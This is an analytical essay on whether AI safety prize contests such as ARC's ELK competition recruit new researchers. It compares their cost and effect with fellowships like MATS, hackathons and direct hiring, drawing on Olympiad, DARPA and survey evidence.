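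The task was a reasonable work sample, because a team responsible for preventing misuse has to imagine it first. OpenAI received hundreds of submissions in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigor, originality, the scale of the possible damage and clarity. About 70% of entrants were concerned about persuasion, including political influence and online radicalization. The winners had more unusual ideas, such as interfering with the dose of a patient's medicine or disrupting flights by radio, and the best entries included proofs of concept. That difference could help an employer identify people who notice what others miss.

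OpenAI gave each of the ten winners $25,000 in credits for its models. The credits would help someone build or test something, but they wouldn't cover a newcomer's living expenses during a job search. They presumably cost OpenAI less than the same amount in cash, since it was giving away its own service.

OpenAI named nine of the ten winners but did not mention hiring any of them. It could have hired someone later without announcing it, or an entrant who just missed the top ten. OpenAI had promised only to look for candidates, so it could have kept that promise by interviewing several people and hiring none.

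Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast largely about AI, was more open about using his contest to recruit. His *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026) offered $20,000 for the three best essays of up to 1,000 words, and he called hiring a research collaborator the "not-so-secret point of this whole contest". Entrants chose among four questions, including how AI companies will make money and what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its wealth. The job was to help him research questions like these, so it wouldn't necessarily count as a safety position.

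Patel explained why he hadn't simply advertised the job. He expected an advertisement to bring in 1,000 CVs, none of which would show whether the applicant could make sense of a lot of technical arguments. Like Karnofsky, he urged people not to be deterred by a lack of expertise, because he wanted someone who could learn an unfamiliar subject quickly.

He received over 600 essays. If they averaged close to the limit, reading them all once would take about 40 hours. That is a lot of work to fill one position, though perhaps reasonable when hiring a close collaborator. The top two winners were already established professionals. *Blog prize winners* (2026) reports that first prize went to Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and second prize to Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize.

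Neither seems a likely candidate for a job as someone else's researcher. Patel had allowed for this by letting people enter without wanting the job and by warning that a win wouldn't guarantee an offer. Whoever wrote the best essay was always unlikely to be the best available candidate. The several hundred losing essays were probably the useful part of the contest for hiring, since someone who wrote one might be both capable and available. It's unclear whether he has hired anyone.

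Entrants to the contest could also have had a language model write their essays, a problem ARC hardly had to consider in 2022. Patel let entrants use models for research, and chose questions on which he found the models' own answers unsatisfying. Several readers still thought a model had written the third-placed essay. They may have been wrong, because the software that detects such writing makes mistakes. But an employer who reads a polished essay can no longer be sure how much of the thinking was the candidate's, and will need an interview or a supervised task to find out.

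For comparison, the journalism outlet ChinaTalk opened a contest in 2026 for work on AI and China, with a $50,000 prize pool and a grant from Coefficient Giving. It described the contest as its recruiting drive for new researchers and writers, and told readers who wanted to work there that entering was their "best way in". The jobs are remote, and entry-level salaries start at $100,000.

The format of ChinaTalk's contest avoids some of the problems with ELK. Entrants first send one paragraph on each of up to three ideas. If the staff like an idea, they give feedback and pay $250, and the entrant then has a few weeks to carry it out. ChinaTalk accepts videos, software and data analysis as well as essays, so people can choose the kind of work they hope to be hired for. The $250 is a small payment for several weeks of work, but people with an unpromising idea find out after spending only an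 hour on a paragraph.

The first deadline was August 23, 2026, so it's too early to expect much news of hires. But if Austin was right, ChinaTalk's earlier competition with Manifold led to the hiring of an editor.

### What the contests with known hires had in common

Most of the winners' later positions are unknown, so the contests that led to positions can't be properly compared with those that didn't. The few known cases suggest that it matters whether an opening is available when the contest ends. Turner was applying for an internship with the idea that won him a prize. Sam Marks joined MATS's first full-sized cohort within months of winning his ELK prize. An unaffiliated winner of the AI Alignment Prize in January 2018 had no program of that size to apply to.

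An organizer with a vacancy can offer the job to people who do well in the contest, as ChinaTalk reportedly did. But this works only if they want the job, and Patel's results show that a large cash prize and an open question can attract people who already have better jobs. An organizer who mainly wants to hire might do better to use the winners' list as publicity and invite a wider group of entrants to interview. OpenAI's promise to consider "top contenders" allowed for this, but it isn't known whether the company did it.

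This evidence rests on very few people. Outside ARC's contests, Turner is the only probable newcomer known to have taken a safety position. The only person reportedly hired by an organizer is the ChinaTalk editor, but that job was in journalism, and the only evidence for the hire is one commenter's recollection.

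## Whether the contest changed anyone's path

Sam Marks won ARC's largest ELK prize in March 2022 and had a safety fellowship by that summer, but he might have become a safety researcher without the contest. A fellowship would want to accept anyone who can devise a good training method within a few weeks, and someone who spends part of January on a problem about truthful AI is probably interested in AI safety already. Ability and interest make people more likely to win a prize and to get a job, so we should expect winners to do well even if the prizes had no effect.

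The growth of the field makes it harder to tell whether a contest changed someone's path. In the summer after the ELK contest, MATS ran its first full-sized cohort and ARC offered internships. People with some interest in alignment had more places to apply in 2022 than in 2018, whether or not they had entered a contest. Nicholas Schiefer seems to have started at Anthropic about two months after ARC announced the results. Hiring often takes several weeks, so he may have been talking to the company before he knew he had won.

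### Counting the researchers a contest added

Choose a date some time after the contest, say three years. For each entrant, let p be the chance of having a safety career by then, given that the contest took place. Let q be the chance in a world where nobody ran the contest but everything else was the same. The number of researchers the contest added is the sum of the differences over all entrants:

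researchers added = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

Suppose six newcomers enter a contest and later take safety jobs. We know they took the jobs, so p is 1 for each of them. If each had a 50% chance of taking such a job without the contest, q is 0.5, and the contest added 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 researchers. An organizer who counted all six would claim twice the real effect.

The answer depends heavily on q, which nobody can observe:

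| Each newcomer's chance of a safety job anyway | Researchers added by the six (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.6 |

The same arithmetic applies to the three ELK winners who were probably newcomers and probably took safety positions. If each had a 90% chance of entering the field anyway, the contest added 0.3 researchers through them, and if each had a 10% chance, it added 2.7. Reasonable people could disagree widely within that range about the chance for someone like Marks, who had the mathematical ability to do many other things but was evidently curious about alignment.

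The sum covers all entrants because losing can also change people's paths. For those who gave up after losing, p is lower than q, so they lower the total. In the invented example, suppose another ten entrants lost and dropped the subject, and each had a one in ten chance of a safety career without the contest. The contest would then have added two researchers rather than three.

The formula leaves out two effects that could matter. Some people who read about a contest but never entered may still have become interested in the field, which would make the true number higher. But a newcomer who takes one of a fixed number of places keeps someone else out, which would make it lower. If Marks hadn't joined MATS, for example, another applicant would probably have taken the place, so the contest might have improved the cohort a little without adding anyone to the field.

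A contest could also bring someone into safety sooner. If an entrant moved into the field in 2022 instead of 2024, a count of researchers made in 2025 would be the same, but the entrant would have done two more years of work. That could be worth quite a lot in a young field.

### What entrants said about their own choices

The simplest way to estimate q is to ask people what they would have done without the contest. Several entrants have volunteered an answer, and most describe a change in effort. Scott Garrabrant wrote more because of the AI Alignment Prize, but he already worked in the field. The LessWrong newcomer whose early ELK award made them want to try harder is a better sign for recruitment, though trying harder at a contest is a much smaller step than changing careers.

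Other people described a change in confidence, though it didn't last long for one reader of Karnofsky's post. The manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who tried ELK became more optimistic that humanity could solve the problem. The manager thought this was partly because they had recently read some very pessimistic debates about AI, and didn't mention changing jobs.

There is less evidence that contests reached people with no previous interest. The software engineer who spent eight hours on the ELK report had occasionally read "terrifying essays about AI" and wanted to help. The machine-learning engineer who hesitated to submit two strategies had some previous exposure to AI safety research. Neither had a safety job, so both could have been newcomers, but they were much more likely than a typical engineer to end up in the field. A contest may have pushed such people to act on an interest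 they already had.

Alexander Turner was applying to CHAI whether or not he won, so the contest probably didn't change his next step. The entrant who was considering a career change and got no reply from ARC may have moved away from the field, at least briefly.

None of these people said a contest led them to a safety job. That is only weak evidence against the contests, because most of them wrote during a contest or within a few months of it. A useful survey of them would have to take place a few years later.

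A contest can also influence newcomers in ways they might not recognize as a turning point. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's ELK results, one entrant disputed the rejection of their fifth proposal, which had earned only an honorable mention. Their model reversed the usual method by taking a question and a possible answer and predicting the predictor's internal state. To answer a question about the diamond, it would try each possible answer and choose the one that best explained the predictor's actual state, allowing for how likely each answer was to begin with.

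An ARC researcher and the entrant discussed the idea in detail. The researcher asked for a more precise description and attacked one version of the idea, and the entrant replied that it was the wrong version. Most beginners would be lucky to get this much attention from a specialist. It could plausibly make someone better at research or persuade them that they belonged in the field. But the entrant appears to be the winner whom ARC listed only as "P", so people outside ARC can't check what they did next.

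### Why winners' testimony is hard to trust

Winners have reasons to exaggerate what a prize did for them. In 2018, the apparent funder of the AI Alignment Prize gave this as one argument against paying only for work the prize had caused. That idea came up when a commenter objected to rewarding a paper already under way.

The funder thought there was already too much implicit pressure on winners to claim that the contest had influenced them. The funder also wanted people doing high-quality alignment work to have plenty of money. Paying only for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise would save some money but do little for that goal.

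Others mostly agreed. One person thought the ideal prize would select for both usefulness and counterfactual effect, and that it was worth spending an hour or two looking for a way to do that. If that search failed, they would just reward quality. One of the organizers said the rules made no such distinction and asked for suggestions. The original commenter conceded that the boundary was hard to draw, but thought this paper was clearly on the wrong side of it.

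The same pressure affects what winners say about their careers. They may worry that admitting they would have changed careers anyway could lose them the next grant. Even honest people may misremember how close they were to changing careers before they won. So we should give somewhat more weight to a winner's admission that a prize made little difference, like Turner's account of his internship application, than to a winner's thanks for the prize.

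Organizers could get better answers by asking people on the entry form which safety positions they had already applied for and what they expected to be doing in two years. Entrants would answer before knowing whether they had won, and somebody other than the funder could keep the answers from the judges. A follow-up could compare what people did with what they had planned. This wouldn't give q exactly, since plans often fail, but it would be much better than relying on the winners' memories.

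### Comparing entrants on either side of the prize line

Another method, which doesn't rely on people's opinions, is to compare the later careers of ELK entrants who barely won a full prize with those of entrants who barely missed one. If the two groups were about equally able and equally interested in alignment, any large difference would probably come from the prize. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

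A researcher would compare entrants who narrowly won a full prize with those who narrowly missed one and received an honorable mention, looking at what proportion of each group held safety positions three years later. Some entrants sent several proposals, so the researcher would have to classify each person by their best one.

ARC's inconsistent judging would help here. If the judges had ranked every proposal perfectly, the winners would always be slightly better than the people just below them. But ARC admitted that the judges made mistakes, so luck must have put some people on one side of the line rather than the other. The dispute over the fifth proposal is an example. The ARC researcher had misremembered it and spent part of the discussion looking at a different submission. After reading the right one, the researcher found it more promising than the versions that hidden messages could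 defeat, and sketched a counterexample that seemed likely to work but hadn't yet written it out formally. Another judge, or the same judge on another day, might have given the proposal a full prize.

Luck of this kind is useful only if it's unrelated to people's prospects. ARC's standards shifted during the contest, and early entrants were probably closer to the field, so the researcher should compare early entrants only with other early entrants. It would also be a problem if the judges gave the benefit of the doubt to people they knew.

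The public rules create another difficulty, because a persistent person could use the listed counterexamples and ARC's feedback to keep improving a proposal until it barely qualified for a prize. Persistence probably also helps people get jobs. The cleanest comparison would use only cases the judges considered close, which would require their notes.

It would also require the names of people with honorable mentions, which ARC hasn't published. Those people may have good reasons for wanting privacy. ARC could still do the work itself or give the data to a researcher under an agreement, since it said after the results that it would contact everyone.

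The result would probably be imprecise even with complete data. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of 32 winners and 30% of 24 people with honorable mentions later took safety positions. That gap of 20 percentage points would be a big effect for a prize, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 45 points, so the true effect could be zero or very large. Using only the close cases would make the interval even wider.

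The comparison would also measure only the effect of *winning*, which may be a small part of the contest's effect. People on both sides of the line had read the report, spent days on the problem and received some money. If all of them became more interested in alignment, the contest could have added many researchers even if the two groups' careers looked the same. Measuring the whole effect would require a group of similar people who never heard of the contest, and nobody appears to have assembled one.

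### Olympiad scores and medals

For evidence on a larger scale, we have to look outside alignment. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for Rethink Priorities, found little empirical evidence on that question. It focused mainly on large prizes that set their criteria in advance, but so little research had been published on these that it also used studies of awards for past work.

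The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, offers much better data. Each contestant tries six problems worth seven points apiece. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They matched the scores to databases of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations, and compared people from the same country and year.

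For each extra point, the chance of earning a mathematics doctorate was about one percentage point higher. The average chance was 22%, so a ten-point difference is substantial. Higher scorers also published more and received more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted these outcomes better than points on easier ones.

This supports the idea that a contest can identify people who will be good at research. It's a little surprising, because Olympiad problems have known solutions and contestants must solve them quickly, alone and without books. ELK was closer to research because its problem had no known solution, and people could take weeks over it and discuss it with others. But ARC's judges had to decide whether an imagined counterexample was plausible, whereas Olympiad markers can check a proof. An ELK prize may therefore be a noisier signal than an Olympiad score, even though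 the task was more realistic.

A high score can predict a research career without causing it. The contestants had already passed national selection, and many presumably loved mathematics before they competed. Even together, score, country and year explained only about 15% of the variation in who earned a mathematics doctorate, and more than three quarters of contestants never earned one.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants just above and just below each medal cutoff to see whether a better medal changed their careers. Nobody has made a comparison like this for ELK. Medals depend only on points, and the cutoffs change each year. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. Contestants don't know the cutoffs while solving the problems, so unlike ELK entrants, they can't aim for them.

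| Medal line | Estimated effect on chance of a mathematics doctorate (percentage points) | 95% interval, calculated from the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines together | +1.4 | −3.5 to +6.3 |
| Bronze | −11.1 | −20.9 to −1.4 |
| Gold | +1.0 | −30 to +32 |

The estimates show no clear benefit from a better medal. The bronze result would mean that winning a medal put people off mathematics, which is hard to believe. With a dozen estimates across different medals and outcomes, one odd result could easily be chance. Agarwal and Gaule concluded that, among people with the same score, a better medal seemed to make no difference.

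If alignment prizes work the same way, most of a winner's later success comes from the ability that the prize revealed. But an alignment prize could matter more to a newcomer than a better medal matters to an Olympiad contestant. A student who just misses a silver medal still has a bronze and has represented their country, while someone changing fields who just misses an ELK prize may have nothing to put on a CV, because ARC didn't publish the honorable mentions. The study also couldn't rule out a moderate effect, even with thousands of observations for its main estimate, so we probably can't learn much from 56 ELK awards.

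Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematics publications than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They couldn't establish why. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, but their contestants may also have been more interested in using the Olympiad to get a university place than in mathematics. In either case, doing well in a contest wasn't enough to produce a researcher. An alignment contest could similarly fail to recruit winners who can't move to Berkeley or who entered mainly for the money.

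### Whether awards bring people to a topic

A prize might also recruit people who never entered, by making its subject look important. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 scientific prizes and more than 11,000 topics associated with their winners. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way for ten years before the prize, using six measures that included the number of papers and the number of scientists publishing on the topic for the first time. They then compared the topics over the following ten years.

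By the tenth year, the prizewinning topics were gaining 36.7% more new entrants than the matched ones. Of these new entrants, 46.3% were at the start of their publishing careers. Beginners may make up just as large a share of new entrants to other topics, so this figure alone doesn't show that prizes especially attract them.

The growth doesn't seem to have come from extra funding. In a subset of 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, Jin and colleagues found that funding stayed about the same after the prize. The link with growth was stronger for prizes that rewarded recent work, and prize money was associated with somewhat more growth. They describe these relationships as statistical, not causal. A prize committee may notice that a topic is about to grow before the publication figures show it, in which case the topic would have grown without the prize.

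These findings give some support to an argument from the 2018 discussion. One commenter said that if the prize was meant to raise the prestige of AI safety, it didn't matter whether it had prompted the winning work, as long as people trusted that the work was useful. A prize for a good paper that already existed could still draw other researchers to the subject.

But most of the prizes in the study honored scientists in established disciplines for work they had already done. A student interested in the topic could find a supervisor and a university department. Alignment contests usually asked for new work and lasted for weeks or months, and few people outside the field had heard of them. So it would be wrong to expect the ELK contest to increase the number of newcomers by a third. The study also counts someone as a new entrant after a single paper. Many of those people could have then gone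 back to their previous work, and someone who did the same in AI safety would not have made a career of it.

### The DARPA driving challenges

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles, held in 2004, 2005 and 2007, were closer to alignment contests in that DARPA announced the task and the prize before the teams did the work. In the first race, the best vehicles got stuck after a few miles. By 2007, vehicles were driving through the streets of an abandoned army base.

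Many participants had impressive careers afterwards. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that many key researchers from the challenges were leading the industry's work on self-driving cars. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) says that Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009, was arguably a legacy of the challenges, and that most of its key members later left to start their own ventures. It also mentions Kyle Vogt, who was on an MIT team and later co-founded Cruise. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) drew up a family tree of start-ups with roots in the races.

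All of these accounts start with people who succeeded and trace them back to the challenges. The best-known ELK winners came to attention the same way. The accounts don't count the participants who went on to do something else, or compare participants with similar engineers who didn't enter. There seems to be no controlled study of participants' careers. Carnegie Mellon, whose team won in 2007, already had a large robotics institute, so at least some of the talent was in the field before DARPA offered a prize.

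Self-driving cars also benefited from other developments. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* gives a major role to the discovery that graphics chips could greatly speed up training and running neural networks. Some of the participants might have ended up at the same companies anyway, once the technology improved and investors became interested. AI safety has also grown for other reasons since 2022, so the ELK winners who joined AI companies might have done so without the contest.

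The most plausible benefit of the challenges was bringing people together. Defense Media Network credited both the driving races and DARPA's later contest for humanoid robots, which had 23 teams, with helping to create a "can-do research community". Team members spend months building a robot together and get to know people they might later hire or start a company with. Most ELK entrants wrote a proposal alone and sent it to ARC privately, so they had much less chance to form such ties. The gatherings in Berkeley were the nearest equivalent.

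## Whether fellowships, hackathons and direct hiring do it better

An organization that wants more alignment researchers could spend its money on months-long training fellowships, weekend hackathons or direct hiring rather than on prizes. A contest that adds some researchers is still a poor choice if one of these would have added more for the same money.

### How MATS works and where its fellows go

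MATS, which Sam Marks joined after winning his ELK prize, began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). For summer 2022, SERI planned four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial project with a mentor and eight weeks of research in Berkeley. It offered $6,000 for completing the first two parts and another $16,000 at the end, and covered housing. A fellow who finished would receive $22,000, slightly more than the largest ELK prize, without having to compete for it after admission.

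SERI believed that many potential researchers had enough talent but lacked mentors, peers, money or the ability to take risks. A contest does little to solve any of these problems. SERI's plan still left some risk, as one commenter pointed out, because a student might give up other summer plans and then fail the two-week trial.

But SERI wanted applicants who already had research experience, a strong wish to work on alignment and about as much knowledge as an introductory AI safety course provides. It considered mentors' time its main constraint, so it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The complaint that contests reward people already on their way into the field applies to this program too.

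About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to the program's analysis of its own selection process (MATS, 2026). Language models screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the rest on research, technical and other skills. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. The 12-week program offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager.

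MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but it does not give a response rate. If it contacted all 446 alumni it counted around that time, about 28% replied. MATS warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound.

The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. MATS's figures for 106 respondents, sorted by cohort, imply that about 95% worked at AI safety organizations, but its commentary on the same survey gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The cohort figures also put all 18 respondents from one group at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could reasonably count in both categories, but this still looks like a coding error.

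Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded a safety organization or team. Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including 218 from MATS, and found a similar proportion working in safety. He admitted to "eyeballing it a bit" when deciding who counted as working in safety. He estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside their safety teams.

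Both figures are much more complete than anything available for ELK, but neither shows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Alumni of a program that accepts about one applicant in 18 are likely to do well. Some weren't newcomers, since Clay found that 15% of MATS fellows had already done another fellowship. MATS could better estimate its effect by tracking the roughly 63 applicants on its 2026 waiting list and comparing them with fellows who only just got in.

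AI laboratories now run fellowships as well. Anthropic started with a pilot for 10 to 15 people and had taken more than 200 fellows by autumn 2026. The company funds and mentors them for four months while they work on a research question, and they don't need a PhD or experience in machine learning. Anthropic reports that over 65% published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. No alignment contest has reported a hiring rate close to this, but Anthropic selected and supervised the fellows before deciding whether to hire them, so it isn't surprising that many stayed.

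### From a weekend hackathon to a job

Apart Research uses hackathons to find people for its longer programs. Participants have a weekend to produce a short research report. Apart invites the most promising into its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. Some continue to a fellowship of four to six months and write a paper. All of this can be done remotely, so participants can find out whether the work suits them without moving or leaving a job.

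By November 2025, Apart had counted over 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, as well as 485 reports, 105 fellows and 30 placements at more than 20 organizations. That is about one placement for every 170 participants. These are Apart's own counts, and it expects to have missed some people at local sites because it kept limited records of them. Apart doesn't define a placement, but most of its examples are safety jobs.

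Apart's examples include people a contest would ideally find. Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no AI experience before he became a research lead at the AI company Martian. Sami Jawhar joined METR largely because of a hackathon project, which served as a work sample, much as an ELK proposal was supposed to. But Luke Marks estimated that the fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years, so Apart may have sped up his career rather than started it.

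There is also some direct evidence that hackathons reach newcomers. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 33 people came on the first day of a hackathon in Colombia and 25 of them submitted a report. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, nine had at most read about the field or taken a course, and only two had published AI safety research. AI Safety México's group also had almost nobody with research experience, and one of its projects went on to Apart's fellowship.

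Hackathons often offer prizes too. Apart's largest event, in November 2025, had over 1,000 participants and more than $20,000 in prizes. That was at least six times as many participants as ELK had, with about a thirteenth of the prize money. Participants risked a weekend rather than several weeks, many could work alongside others at one of 15 local sites, and those who did well had a way to continue. These advantages seem to matter more than a larger prize would.

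### Hiring without a contest

ARC's two-hour interview and day on site were a much cheaper way to sample people's work than the contest. ARC advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so an hour of a researcher's time cost roughly $138, assuming a mid-range salary and a 2,000-hour year. If one researcher interviewed 40 applicants and then spent eight hours with each of the best eight, that would take 144 hours and cost about $20,000, or 7% of what ARC paid in ELK prizes.

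An interviewer can also raise a counterexample and watch the applicant respond, which is hard to do with a written entry. ARC could have discussed its published ELK report with applicants without paying prizes. But it would have missed people who would enter a contest and not answer a job advertisement. Rejected applicants also learn very little from filling in a short application form.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. They gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications. Many organizations had so few people able to supervise that they couldn't hire anyone who would need a lot of help.

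MATS provides this kind of reference, so it has an interest in the finding. But the explanation is plausible, and it would put someone whose only evidence of ability is a prize at a disadvantage. Some interviewees thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to identify independent researchers. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

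The table compares the routes on the assumption that ARC spent 2.8 hours on each ELK proposal and that a fellowship mentor spends four hours a week on each fellow. The reasons for the 2.8-hour figure are given with the cost calculation below.

| Route | Reach | Selection | Training | Cost | Senior researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK contest | About 160 entrants | One written proposal | A long report and brief feedback | About $1,400 in prizes per proposal | 2.8 hours per proposal |
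| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 applicants | Written application, tests, mentors' rankings | 12 weeks with a mentor | $40,800 per additional fellow | 48 hours per fellow |
| Apart hackathon | 300 or more people per event | A report written in a weekend | A weekend with expert feedback; more for a few | $12,500 per event, or about $42 per person | Not known |
| ARC's 2022 hiring | People who saw the notice | Form, interview, day on site | Almost none before hiring | Mostly staff time | About 10 hours per finalist |

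Contests take much less of senior researchers' time per person than fellowships do, but that time goes to reading proposals, most of which win nothing. In a fellowship, nearly all of the mentors' time goes to people who have already passed a demanding selection process.

### What researchers say brought them in

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named the careers organization 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. The list of common answers includes no contests, though it includes items that only five people named.

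This suggests contests weren't a major route into the field by 2023, but it doesn't show that they were ineffective for the people who entered them. Only six respondents named MATS, which was still small and new. Four people could have named ELK without it appearing on the list. Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants and chose whom to ask, so the respondents weren't a random sample of safety researchers.

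Asya also gives short career histories of eight people, and none mentions a contest. They mostly describe a series of personal contacts. One man met someone at a retreat who offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp. That led to an internship, where he met the person who later hired him. Asya suspects that events, especially in-person ones, get people to take seriously a career change they had only considered in the abstract. Most ELK entrants worked alone, so they would have missed this effect.

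Fellowships can also get credit for people who were already entering the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organization Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. But he had planned to work on AI safety since university, and in 2022 he was already doing safety research on the side with a grant. MATS may well be the reason Apollo exists without having brought Hobbhahn into the field.

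Employers don't seem to think of contests either. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running top organizations in the field were asked how candidates could best improve their skills. Among the programs that several of them mentioned, BlueDot's online AI safety courses came first, followed by five fellowships, including MATS. These answers are advice to job seekers and don't show how the organizations found their own staff.

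### What each added researcher cost

ARC paid $274,000 in ELK prizes. The full cost also includes staff time, but ARC hasn't published its hours. At Erich Grunewald's guessed rate, judging the proposals would have taken 276 hours. Doubling this to allow for answering questions, finding counterexamples and writing up the results gives 552 hours, or 2.8 per proposal. At $138 an hour, the staff time comes to about $76,000, which brings the total to about $350,000. This estimate leaves out the time ARC spent writing the ELK report, since the report was part of its research anyway.

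The number of researchers the contest added is far less certain. The estimates below subtract the chance that each person would have had a safety career without the contest.

- The low estimate is 0.3. It assumes that the three winners who were probably newcomers each had a 90% chance of entering the field anyway, and that the contest changed nobody else's career.
- The middle estimate is 3. It gives the same three people a 50% chance, which adds 1.5 researchers, and assumes another 1.5 among all the other entrants.
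- The high estimate is 10. It gives the three a 10% chance, which adds 2.7, and assumes that the contest also added about one in 20 of the other entrants.

| Researchers added | Prize money only, each | With staff time, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $913,000 | $1,170,000 |
| 3 | $91,000 | $117,000 |
| 10 | $27,000 | $35,000 |

Staff time affects the middle figure much less than the number of researchers does. The figure falls to about $98,000 if ARC spent only 276 hours at $75 an hour, and rises to $158,000 if it spent 1,000 hours at $200. But salaries probably understate what ARC gave up, because it had only two researchers, who could have been doing research instead.

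The calculation leaves out the value of the entrants' unpaid time, which would raise the total cost but not ARC's. It also attributes the whole cost to recruitment, although ARC was partly paying for ideas and for people to understand its work. Valuing those at $150,000 would lower the middle estimate to about $67,000 per researcher.

The $117,000 is the cost of a researcher who wouldn't otherwise have been in the field, so it isn't directly comparable with the $40,800 that Kidd gives for each additional MATS fellow, which is the cost of a place. At $40,800 a place, MATS would match the contest's $117,000 per added researcher if about 35% of its fellows owed their safety careers to it, and would do better than ELK above that share. With ELK's high estimate, MATS couldn't match the contest even if every fellow was an added researcher.

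A fairer comparison counts everyone who later held a safety position, whether or not the program was the reason. If 80% of additional MATS fellows go on to work in safety, each one who does costs about $51,000. At least six ELK winners later held positions that were probably in safety, at a cost of about $58,000 each, including staff time. Apart's recent average costs are $12,500 per hackathon, $1,000 per Studio participant and $5,000 per fellow. At those rates, everyone it had counted by late 2025 would have cost about $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement.

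The three figures are surprisingly close, but that doesn't show the routes are equally good. ELK's six include Jacob Hilton and Beth Barnes, who were already in the field, and exclude anyone whose career is unknown. Kidd's $40,800 is the cost of expanding an existing program, and he doesn't break it down, so it may exclude mentors' time. Apart's costs may have been different in earlier years, and its partners donate computing. Still, the figures suggest that ELK wasn't extremely expensive, which is slightly better than one might expect, since most of its money went to people who may not have needed recruiting.

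### Entries written with a language model

A current language model could presumably produce a plausible ELK proposal in minutes, along with answers to ARC's published counterexamples.

No organizer of an alignment contest seems to have said publicly that AI-written entries ruined it as a test of talent. The best evidence on this comes from fellowships and employers. MATS ran its summer 2026 applications through software that detects AI-written text and reported the results in *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* The software flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answers to the most-answered question were flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers to it appeared entirely human.

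The software can be wrong, particularly about people who use a model to correct their English. MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers disliked AI-written text or whether those applications were weaker in other ways. These were only application answers, and a contest with a $5,000 prize gives people more reason to use a model.

MATS also tested some applicants' research taste by having them evaluate a hypothetical research direction, which is closer to what ELK entrants had to do. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, reviewers marked 24 of the 393 people who took the test as having cheated with AI tools, and it isn't known how many others they missed. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the best group's 64.4, and the scores alone couldn't separate them. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 people in the best group, so cheating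 counted against applicants once reviewers had noticed it.

Employers have the same problem. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home programming test that over 1,000 candidates for engineering jobs at Anthropic have completed. The company hired dozens of them but has had to redesign the test, and Hume warns that models may soon make a test that works well today useless. A contest organizer could ask the best entrants to defend their proposals in a half-hour call before paying them. For ARC's 32 prizes, these calls would have taken about two days.

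Organizers could also allow AI models and judge what people do with them, as ARC does in its 2026 contest. Several of the employers whom MATS interviewed expected junior technical work to become less valuable within two to five years and research taste to become more valuable. It might therefore be more useful to test whether people can choose between ten ideas from a model than whether they can come up with the first idea themselves.

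### Whether contests still add anything

Contests and fellowships can work together. SERI took applications for its 2022 summer program until late May, more than two months after the ELK results. Applicants had to answer questions written by the mentors, who included Beth Barnes, an ELK winner. Someone who had just spent thirty hours on ELK was well prepared for these questions and had some evidence of ability. The fellowship could then provide months of supervision, which a contest doesn't.

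There were few such programs in 2022. MATS alone now runs three fellowships a year, and it accepts only a small fraction of the people who want a place. If mentors are the main shortage, a contest that produces another hundred applicants mostly adds competition for the same places. Fellowships have also adopted the best feature of contests, which is judging people by a sample of their work. Applicants to a MATS stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together take a five-hour engineering test.

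But selection for fellowships is unreliable. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. The test of research taste predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the main application score did, and the two scores were almost unrelated. A conceptual exercise may therefore reveal something that a CV and a coding test don't. A good contest entry might do the same, but nobody has checked whether the exercise or a contest entry predicts how well a fellow performs.

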